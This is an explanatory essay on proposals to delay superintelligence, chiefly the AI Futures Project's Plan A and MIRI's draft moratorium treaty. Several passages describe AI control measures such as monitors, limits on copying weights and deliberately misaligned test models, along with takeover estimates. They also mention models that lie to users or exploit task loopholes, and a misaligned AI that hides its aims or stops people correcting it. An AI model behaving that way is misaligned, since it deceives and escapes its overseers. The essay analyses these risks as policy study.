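# Delaying strong AI until the 2040s: the proposals and the arguments for and against

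## What would be delayed, and from what date

Strong AI is an informal term for any artificial intelligence at or above human level. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to delay its most capable forms from around 2030 until 2040 or later. The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, an agreement in which the United States and China would check each other's compliance and delay superintelligence until 2040. Other people want an earlier stop with no fixed end, a much shorter slowdown, or no delay at all. They disagree about danger and politics, but the debate also depends on which kind of AI would be delayed and when it would arrive if nobody interfered.

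### Levels of capability

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable person can do. Top-expert-level AI is as good as the best human specialists across fields, so one system could do the work of both a leading oncologist and a leading chip designer. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

Writers often use these labels interchangeably, and "AGI" causes the most confusion. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey report from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project, in charts of its own forecasts, uses "AGI" for AI that at least equals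 top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. People who give different dates for AGI may therefore mean different systems.

The gaps between the levels could be short. Once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, each generation may help produce a better one, in a rapid, self-reinforcing process that researchers call an intelligence explosion. Whether this will happen is disputed, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* attributes the idea to "some experts". *AI 2040* gives dates for it in its branch without an agreement. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consulting firm's guide to the scenario, that branch has AI that can replace a company's programmers in early 2030, AI at the level of top experts late that year and superintelligence in early 2031. These dates come from a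 modelled story, and nobody has observed anything like the process it describes.

A fast rise in AI capability matters because methods of alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, may work at one level and fail at the next. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, explains the plan's dividing line in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that top-expert-level systems are close enough to present ones that present alignment techniques might roughly work on them, and that if the techniques fail, guards and monitors could still keep the systems inside secured data centres. He does not believe this would contain a superintelligence.

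"Delaying strong AI" can thus mean different things. Under Plan A, governments would let AI reach top-expert level by 2035, pause there, and resume progress towards superintelligence in 2040. Top-expert-level AI would arrive four or five years later than in the plan's scenario without an agreement, but the world would have and use it throughout the pause. For someone who fears mass unemployment or the misuse of expert-level biology, this plan is only a partial delay. Supporters of a moratorium want a halt well below that level, at or near the capability of the systems that exist when the halt begins.

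### Why limits fall on compute

Most proposals target compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. People measure it in chips, often as equivalents of Nvidia's H100 processor, or in individual arithmetic operations (FLOP). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that of its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much.

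Compute is easier to control than programs or published methods because it depends on physical chips, and only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Astral Codex Ten names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. The US and Chinese governments, or states close to them, have authority over all of these firms. Most of the chips go into data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Sales records help to trace the rest. A government that knows where the chips are and what they are running can limit the training of new systems without policing every researcher.

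Controlling AI through compute becomes less effective over time because chips and algorithms improve every year. A training run that needs an enormous data centre now may later fit on a university department's equipment. Alexander concludes that an agreement based on compute has to achieve its purpose within a few decades at most. The same trend complicates any fixed ceiling on FLOP, since developers learn to get more capability out of each operation.

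### The date without a delay

A delay lasts from the date the technology would otherwise have arrived until the date the limit ends. An agreement can set the end date, but the date the technology would otherwise have arrived is a guess.

In announcing *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote that superintelligence would have appeared in 2030 without action by the two governments, which makes 2040 a delay of ten years. They chose 2030 as an input to the scenario. According to Hamamoto, that year marks the full automation of AI research, and when work on the scenario began, Thomas Larsen, the lead author, gave roughly even odds of reaching that point by then. More generally, the group thinks AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. Counted from 2026, that range makes 2040 a delay of about four to thirteen years.

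Their forecasts have also moved a good deal. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, was published in January 2026. It lists each forecaster's past medians, the dates by which they gave even odds that top-expert-level AI, or something close to it, would exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group, had a median of roughly 2050 in early 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland moved his from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then pushed it back to January 2035.

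Both men have since moved their forecasts earlier again. Their group, the AI Futures Project, tracks what it calls the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar shift. In August the group shortened its forecasts slightly again. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, then gave 60% for an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after discounting a model that he thought was too confident. The group has posted no timelines update since 16 August, but Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that he saw about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

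In the August update, the forecasters also settled on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention. This is the right baseline for measuring a delay, because measuring from a forecast that already allowed for regulation would count part of the slowdown twice.

The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a much later estimate. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists under the institute's demanding definition. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047. If the experts' central date is right, a ceiling on superintelligence that governments lift in 2040 would delay nothing, because nobody could have reached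 superintelligence by then. Alexander concedes that the plan hardly matters if AI is heading only for a few useful innovations in the 2040s.

| Forecaster | What arrives | Central date | Years left until 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, course without a deal | Superintelligence | 2030 (assumed) | 10 |
| Kokotajlo, in the AI Futures Project's January 2026 list | Top-expert-level AI | December 2030 | 9 |
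| Lifland, in the same list | Top-expert-level AI | January 2035 | 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | None |

Only the top row concerns superintelligence. Superintelligence would come after the lower levels, so the other rows imply a delay that is, if anything, shorter than the table suggests.

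Neither camp's forecasts deserve much deference. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice organisation, found that every group of experts had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looked especially reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has lately erred on the slow side. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The testing organisation METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The AI Futures forecasters erred on the fast side, since by their own grading events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed they depicted in 2025. Software tasks are also a narrow guide to when AI will outdo professionals in every desk job.

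A median of 2050 still leaves room for an early arrival. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039. This estimate is rough, since medians from two separate questions do not strictly multiply, but it means that even someone who accepts the later date could want an agreement in reserve. Whether preparing one in advance is worthwhile is harder to judge, and depends on drawbacks that the forecasts don't cover.

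### From an unpopular idea to a detailed plan

According to Katja Grace, until the early 2020s people who feared extinction from AI mostly tried to make the technology safe and dismissed the idea of slowing it. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) argued for reconsidering that idea. By slowing down, she meant a general drop in the speed of progress, a shift of effort away from the riskiest work, and a halt to particular kinds of system until researchers are highly confident they are safe. She also collected objections that people still raise. They held that a slowdown might hold back the United States or the most careful companies and let reckless developers take the lead, that coordinating the whole world looked hopeless, and that campaigning for a slowdown would alienate friends inside the AI companies. She took these three from a post by Scott Alexander, who later helped write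 both *AI 2027* and Plan A.

Grace replied that restraint is common. Her examples include nuclear energy, human cloning and geneticists' 1970s pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. She also noted that US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines for some three decades, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. These examples are good evidence that societies hold back valuable technologies, but weaker evidence that rival states would do so when each expects a decisive military advantage. Grace acknowledged that governments may have given up some weapons because they were of little use. She claimed only that the first guess about whether AI can be slowed should be "probably", and that people should think hard before ruling it out.

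The idea reached the newspapers in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not stop, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading developer paused. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not call for a slowdown.

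*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was a forecast in the form of a story with two endings. In one the race continues, and in the other the leading developers slow down. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors stated that the work was "not a recommendation or exhortation". They thought the year in the title was the most likely one, but their median estimates were later, and much of the press coverage missed this distinction. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

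Fifteen months later, Kokotajlo, Larsen and most of the same team published *AI 2040* as a recommendation. They argue that most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible, detailed account of their success, and they wrote such an account for their own proposal. They do not expect governments to follow it, but Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good".

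People who argue about the pace of AI now hold four main positions. Supporters of a managed delay want governments to let AI advance in step under inspection and to put off superintelligence until about 2040. Supporters of an open-ended moratorium want work on more capable systems to stop until developers can show that superintelligence would be safe. Supporters of a short slowdown want to keep most of the present speed but spend months, or at most a few years, on safety when AI is about to automate its own research. Opponents of any deliberate slowdown want development to continue at the pace that companies and markets set, some because they expect AI to spread slowly through the economy anyway.

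## The plan for a verified slowdown ending in 2040

Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo published Plan A on 9 July 2026 as a story that runs from 2027 to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as inspection and economics. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan, and explains in the introduction that the consequences in the story are predictions of what would happen if governments adopted it.

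Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the US government makes only good choices in the story, while every other government follows its own interests and tries to thwart the United States when that serves those interests. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a complaint from Richard Ngo, who helped to criticise drafts, that readers cannot easily tell which events the authors hope for and which they included for realism. The complaint is fair. Writing out a story can expose a missing step in a plan, but it cannot show that a real government would carry out the plan, and the authors assume that one does.

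Kokotajlo listed for Lawfare the problems the delay is meant to solve, in order of priority: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, unemployment, and terrorists with biological weapons. He ranks concentration of power second because someone would still control a perfectly obedient AI. The head of a company with an army of obedient superintelligences might be able to take over a country. Several of the plan's rules are meant to prevent this and would look excessive as safety measures alone.

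### From a race to an agreement

In Hamamoto's summary of the story, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but it does not change the race between companies. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. In 2029 the president declares that the race to superintelligence must end and proposes cooperation to China.

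China accepts because its leaders already worry about unrest, job losses and rogue AI, and they fear what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Alexander adds that China is behind, so it would gain from an enforced tie. The American lead also gives Washington a reason to refuse, and here the plan relies on its assumption that American leaders will act wisely.

The first measures are crude but quick. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish big purchases and sales of chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other until both are confident that little remains hidden. All new training stops, but companies can still run existing models for customers (inference) while technicians fit the data centres with devices that would reveal any training. By the end of 2029, most other countries have joined a body called the Consortium.

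In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo says that each country in the Consortium regulates its own companies, rather than leaving this to a world regulator, and that everyone can check what the others are doing. He compares this arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs planned together constantly even while Soviet agents spied on the Manhattan Project.

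Smaller countries have less say. Alexander describes them as close to observers, who follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. According to Hamamoto, the United States gets 35% of compute and robots, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. Most of that 45% goes to nuclear powers and to countries with data centres or chip factories.

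Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that he partly regretted a story in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks that domestic rules would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project on 5 August, suggests that the United States might start alone and extend its rules abroad later. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods, so a slower American industry would slow China too.

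That post offers several tools, all of which the group calls tentative:

- Government could impose a temporary pause, for instance by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers.
- It could then require them to spend at least 70% on customers and 25% on published safety research.
- As an alternative to those quotas, it could let companies use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
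- Eventually it could set a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would estimate for each company.

To illustrate the last tool, the group supposed that development at full speed carried a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that American regulation might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These figures are examples, not measurements, but they show why the group sees domestic rules as a step toward an international agreement rather than a replacement for one.

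### Research in the open

Training resumes in 2030 under four principles: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. Transparency is the most radical of these. Ajeya Cotra, who works on risk assessment at METR, examines it in Planned Obsolescence. Roughly, everyone can see anything that a researcher inside an AI company can see, such as training code or model designs, and anyone can run the same experiments. The exceptions include customers' data, people's conversations with chatbots, and the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

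The Consortium relies on this openness to make its rules. Each government can see what the others' companies are doing, object to a practice and negotiate a ban, so governments do not have to agree in advance on a complete list of dangerous practices. Openness also makes it hard for a company to train hidden loyalties into a model, such as secretly serving the company's owner while an army or a ministry depends on it.

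Cotra bases her case for the rule on her experience of working without it. METR recently assessed the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its staff had to explain in advance how each piece of information they wanted to publish bore on misalignment. They could ask about dangers they had already thought of, but could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything they wanted. For months only a small group within METR could discuss the material. When other specialists saw it, they raised many points that the group had not considered.

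Cotra argues that with full transparency, outside scientists could follow up anything that looked odd and discuss it with anyone from the first day. Enforcement would also be simpler. Regulators would not need to define every borderline case, because researchers at rival companies would notice when someone broke the spirit of a rule and would have the knowledge and motive to complain.

She acknowledges that the US government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the country would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, and warns that anything short of total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust the AI systems. Her evidence is good on what auditors miss today, but an exercise with four cooperative companies is a weaker guide to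 how rival states would behave.

Publication also gives every new method to anyone who is cheating on the agreement. The plan is meant to limit this by making new methods rarer. Companies would have less reason to pay for discoveries because they would share the benefits with all their competitors. The Consortium also steers companies towards improving their systems with bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a published algorithm. It is uncertain how much these measures would slow discovery, since a discovery might still repay its cost in the months before competitors adopted it.

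### Dozens of companies at the frontier

Kokotajlo attributes the spread of capability to the slow pace and the open research. If the leaders cannot race ahead and have to publish their methods, others catch up. In the story, dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier.

He wants this mainly to prevent a monopoly in which a few chief executives or one president control all the most capable AI. With many equivalent products on sale, no single company could use its systems to manipulate an election without competition or scrutiny. He also wants to close the gap between what companies have internally and what the public knows about. He says it would be better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last, but they are now starting with their own.

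Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, does not agree with everything in the plan but praises this part. He contrasts it with the idea that safety means secrecy, with the strongest models open only to laboratories, governments and chosen partners. With wide access, more people could try to misuse an expert-level system. The plan relies on monitored data centres to limit this, because customers would use the models there without having their own copies.

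### The ceiling and the hold

From the early 2030s, the United States and China set a limit on how capable any AI may be, and raise it at the same time and rate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the systems and sell access to them. According to Hamamoto, the group proposed in a September summary for policymakers that regulators judge this work by safety cases, which are documented arguments that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

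Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread development over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. Lifland estimates, in figures Hamamoto reproduces, that about six years would pass between the automated coder and AI capable of taking over, compared with about one year in a race. The authors still expect the economy to grow faster than ever before, so the plan is a slowdown only compared with a race.

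A collapse of the agreement would become more dangerous as the ceiling rises, because the world keeps building data centres. Kokotajlo warns that a new race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much compute and go faster than the old one. The plan therefore calls for data centres built under the agreement to be ones that the parties would destroy if it failed.

In 2035 the best systems reach top-expert level, and the governments stop raising the ceiling. Safety then depends on control, which means arranging things so that an AI could do little harm even if it wanted to. Alexander describes the precautions:

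- Data connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices.
- AIs from other companies and countries watch everything a system does and report suspicious behaviour to human monitors.
- Developers keep to models that reason in readable text, since they no longer gain enough from racing to give this up.
- Teams of people, and AIs playing the part of hostile ones, constantly test the defences.
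- Researchers create some misaligned models on purpose, under strict isolation, to learn what they would do and how well they can hack or manipulate.

If a system escaped anyway, the authorities would be ready to bargain with it. Hamamoto notes that in the story, these arguments from control begin to reach their limits during the pause, which makes the alignment work more urgent.

AI systems would do most of that work, which creates a circular problem because people would be relying on research by systems they do not yet trust. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the Kokotajlo interview, lists steps intended to solve this problem. Researchers would first get useful work out of the untrusted systems while keeping them under guard. They would use that work, along with better training data, redesigned training and interpretability (methods for reading what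 happens inside a model), to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to stay so in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment and develop systems that people can understand much better, or even prove safe.

Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, would need a few years to solve the problem. He rejects the idea of solving it in three months, partly because a misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, in which case developers could not rely on testing to find faults and then repair them.

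Nobody has tried anything like this at the necessary scale, and some sympathetic readers expect it to fail. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also quoted by thezvi, thinks that humans and AIs working together on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He still calls the plan the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, and he thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop completely.

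### The handover in 2040

By 2040 in the story, the best AIs follow values that the public can inspect, and far more people share power over them than in 2026. Regulators gradually relax the limits. Institutions hand over more and more equipment and decisions to AI, until humans can no longer shut it all down, and a careful advance towards superintelligence begins.

Alexander separates the handover from the advance to superintelligence. In the handover, AIs get the final say over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, which includes nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making policy. If a leader attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear launch for no reason, an aligned AI would refuse. He thinks people could reasonably trust expert-level AIs with this before anyone had a method certain to work on superintelligence. The authors put the two events close together for the sake of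 the story. If the AIs advised waiting until 2100 to build superintelligence, Alexander would let them wait.

The 2040 end date is less firm than it looks. Under Plan A, the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment, and thezvi reports that its authors would prefer a slower handover than the one it describes. Alexander writes of spending about ten years with expert-level AI, while the published schedule allows five.

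The handover is the least developed part of the plan. In reply to a reader, a member of the AI Futures Project agreed that it may be very difficult to make AIs philosophically competent enough for the role, and wished that more careful thought had gone into this. The gap is serious because reversibility is one of the plan's principles and nobody could reverse the handover.

### Why the authors would not wait longer

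If alignment is so hard, a longer delay might seem safer. Alexander gives four reasons for finishing within a decade or two.

Most importantly, agreements decay. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and the arrangement expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement collapsed after fifty years without progress, the world would be in the same position as when the agreement began.

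Inspectors would miss some chips, which a cheating government could use in a secret project. The AI Futures Project calculates that the government would need more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive advantage. Limits on compute also become less effective as chips and algorithms improve, and Alexander thinks that stopping this trend entirely could take either a general economic slowdown or measures that look authoritarian.

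His remaining reason, which is not in the plan's main text, is that waiting leaves the world exposed to disasters that advanced AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, or "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules. He also includes slower problems such as falling birth rates and failing politics. Over five years, he worries much less about all these risks than about dangerous AI. But they accumulate while each year of alignment work lowers the risk from AI, so extending the delay is worthwhile only as long as another year removes more danger than it adds. Alexander thinks this consideration alone would allow a somewhat longer delay than the others, but still decades rather than centuries.

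These reasons support having a deadline, but not 2040 specifically. The treaties he cites lasted from two years to a few decades, and the figure for secret projects comes from the authors' own model. The reasons also mainly support reaching trustworthy AI soon. Alexander believes that once such AI controls the most dangerous weapons, most of the pressure to hurry disappears, so he could accept waiting until 2100 for superintelligence.

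### The plans the authors rank lower

The group used the letters A to D internally for different strategies before it published this plan, according to the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. Kokotajlo described the choice to Lawfare as a flowchart for American politicians. Its first question is whether the United States should race through the intelligence explosion faster than China can. Politicians who say no look for an agreement, which leads to Plan A or to Plan S, a worldwide halt. Those who say yes, or who see no alternative, can choose among several ways to race.

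Lifland compared most of the plans in a supplement, and the table gives his median estimates as Hamamoto reports them. They are conditional on the United States attempting each plan from early 2029. The last column instead shows the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

| Plan | What happens | From automated coder to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of happening |
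|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China and open research | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI and spends the added lead on safety | About 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its companies through regulation, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
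| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

All these numbers are personal judgements. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise values, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Even under Plan A, his figures imply that the future falls short of great in about four in ten of the cases where humans avoid a takeover, assuming a great future requires avoiding one.

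Under Plan B, the president merges the main American laboratories into one project and leads a coalition against countries that stay outside. Other governments ask how they can check what the Americans are doing and get no satisfactory answer. Cyberattacks escalate to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between trusting the AIs and moving closer to war. The authors think this plan could gain more time than Plan C if done well, but they fear that a real government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

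In Plan C, talks with China fail because the United States will not admit Chinese inspectors. The leading American company pauses just before fully automating its research, but competitors catch up and it resumes after a few months. The authors think this is too little time for small, hurried safety teams. They disagree about the chance of an AI takeover on this path. Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about half, Halstead at a third and Greenblatt at 20%.

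Under Plan D, the closest to present policy, companies devote at least 1% of their resources to safety and otherwise go as fast as they can. The authors reject it because they expect companies to lose control of their systems. Even if companies kept control, a chief executive or president might use the systems to become a dictator, and other nuclear powers might go to war to avoid being dominated. The authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under this plan also vary, from Kokotajlo's 10% to Greenblatt's 55%.

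All five authors who gave odds think Plan D is the most likely outcome. Larsen puts it at 50%, and the others at 25 to 30%. They give Plan A at most 15%, although Rodriguez and Cox report a range of 5 to 20% for Plan A "or something like it". After publication, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for government powers to slow development, which encouraged Kokotajlo.

The authors estimate that Plan A, if adopted, would still carry a 19 to 30% risk of a takeover. In his interview, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe lower, at about 15%, but still compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

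Greenblatt argues that an unlikely plan is still worth promoting because even a partial or badly executed version would help, since verification and strong transparency alone would achieve much of the benefit. The AI Futures Project also notes, in *Additional research for Plan A*, that nobody has publicly worked out a rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. That is a fair reply to critics who offer only slogans, but the comparison favors Plan A because the group spent most of a year on it and describes its rivals far more briefly, so the rivals have had less chance to be improved.

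Plan S is the exception to the ranking. In that branch, a president declares that nobody should build superintelligence, and China agrees to a worldwide halt. Existing models keep running, but governments ban research into better algorithms, and progress falls to a tenth of its former speed or less. The authors are sympathetic to this plan and think it might even be better than Plan A, because it is simpler and well-meaning regulators who lacked expertise would be less likely to get it wrong.

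They still prefer Plan A, because they expect even a well-run shutdown to collapse into another race within a decade or so. Until then, alignment researchers would have only weaker systems to study and would learn less from them. Someone who trusts governments to sustain a simple ban, or who doubts that expert-level AI can help solve alignment, has good reason to choose Plan S.

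## The case for a moratorium until superintelligence can be built safely

The AI Futures Project treats a worldwide halt as a close rival to its own plan, but four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, think a halt is the only acceptable course. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They published it in November 2025, eight months before Plan A, and Kokotajlo and Larsen gave them feedback on earlier versions. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI, but nobody could build more capable general systems, possibly for decades.

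### Why the treaty has no end date

Training sets a modern AI system's behavior by automatically adjusting billions or trillions of weights, rather than by having programmers write its goals in code. Engineers cannot tell from the weights why the system made a choice or how it would act in unfamiliar circumstances. Scher and colleagues point out that developers do not fully control even present models. Users can still talk the models into producing forbidden material, and the models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users. Scher and colleagues see little reason for confidence about aligning a superintelligence if companies cannot fix these easier faults, and they see no way to know how many years the work will take.

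Some proponents of a moratorium concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially. But it might also be too short, so they would prepare for a long halt that leaders could end early if safety research went well. If the halt had a fixed end date and the research wasn't finished by then, governments would have to agree on an extension, perhaps while companies were preparing to restart.

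The faults in present models show that developers lack precise control, but they are weaker evidence of how hard it will be to align a much more capable system. The authors use them to support intuitions and do not claim to have proved that alignment is hard. Their argument against setting a date depends only on the weaker claim that nobody knows how hard it is.

This uncertainty would matter less if people could recover from a mistake. A developer can retrain a chatbot that misbehaves, but a misaligned superintelligence might stop people from correcting it or building a rival, possibly by killing them. The paper argues that even a 10% chance of this is intolerable, because governments take strict measures against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

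Supporters of a moratorium cite a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure. Even if the risk from racing to build such AI is high, an open-ended halt may not be the best response, because enforcing one could start a war and a shorter delay might remove most of the danger with fewer downsides.

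Plan A would let AI reach top-expert level by 2035 and put it to work on alignment. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before any system can automate AI research, because such a system could set off an intelligence explosion. They also doubt that it would solve alignment in time. The first human-level systems may be too weak to do so quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. In either case, people would need to have already aligned the systems or be able to get useful work out of secretly hostile ones. Scher and colleagues think neither is likely. Plan A's guards, monitors and rival AIs are meant to get useful work from systems nobody trusts, so much of the disagreement is about how well those precautions would work.

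The authors also reject waiting until AI looks dangerous. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will gain a dangerous ability, and once someone has trained such a system, governments have to control its use as well as further training. In August 2025 the authors thought existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so the draft leaves people fairly free to run them. A treaty signed in 2029, the year of the agreement in Plan A's story, might have to be much more intrusive.

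### Limits on training

In Article I, each government promises not to develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so under the agreement anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

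Article III gives control to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The limits themselves are in Article IV. The times below come from the authors' estimates, which assume that developers use the chips efficiently.

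| Size of a new training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips | Time on 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week | Under two minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve | A week to two years | Two minutes to three hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | More than two years | More than about three hours |

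Before a run in the middle band, the technical body would see all the training code and data. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and developers could use only methods on an official list.

Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation as the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at three times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit, and copies of many of them were public. People could keep running these models, but nobody could train another with as much computation. Developers could not heavily retrain the existing ones either, because the limit for further training is 10²³ FLOP.

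The proposal would ideally limit what an AI can do, but nobody can tell in advance what a training run will produce, so it limits the computation used in training instead. It sets the limits low to leave a margin for better algorithms, and describes them as guesses that need further study.

### Control of chips

Article V covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have to find every such cluster and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, and most large data centres could stay where they are.

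The number 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10²² operations. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, so a cheat with a small hidden cluster would need two years for one prohibited run that a very large data centre could finish in an afternoon.

The deadline looks too optimistic even by the paper's own estimates. An appendix projects that governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those of 1,000 by the tenth day and those of 100 by about the hundredth, but would not register the smallest covered clusters until the second year. This delay affects many sites but few chips, since most of the world's computing power is in large facilities.

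Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also limit annual production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth, so that no country could stockpile chips before leaving the treaty.

Article VII covers how to verify what the chips are used for. The suggested checks are resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of electricity and network traffic. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than ordinary use does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing ordinary use. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

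### A ban on some research

Many people would find Article VIII the hardest to accept. It restricts research into better training methods for general AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. A division of the technical body would decide which work to monitor and which to prohibit. Researchers could still build AI for specific purposes such as drug discovery or climate modelling.

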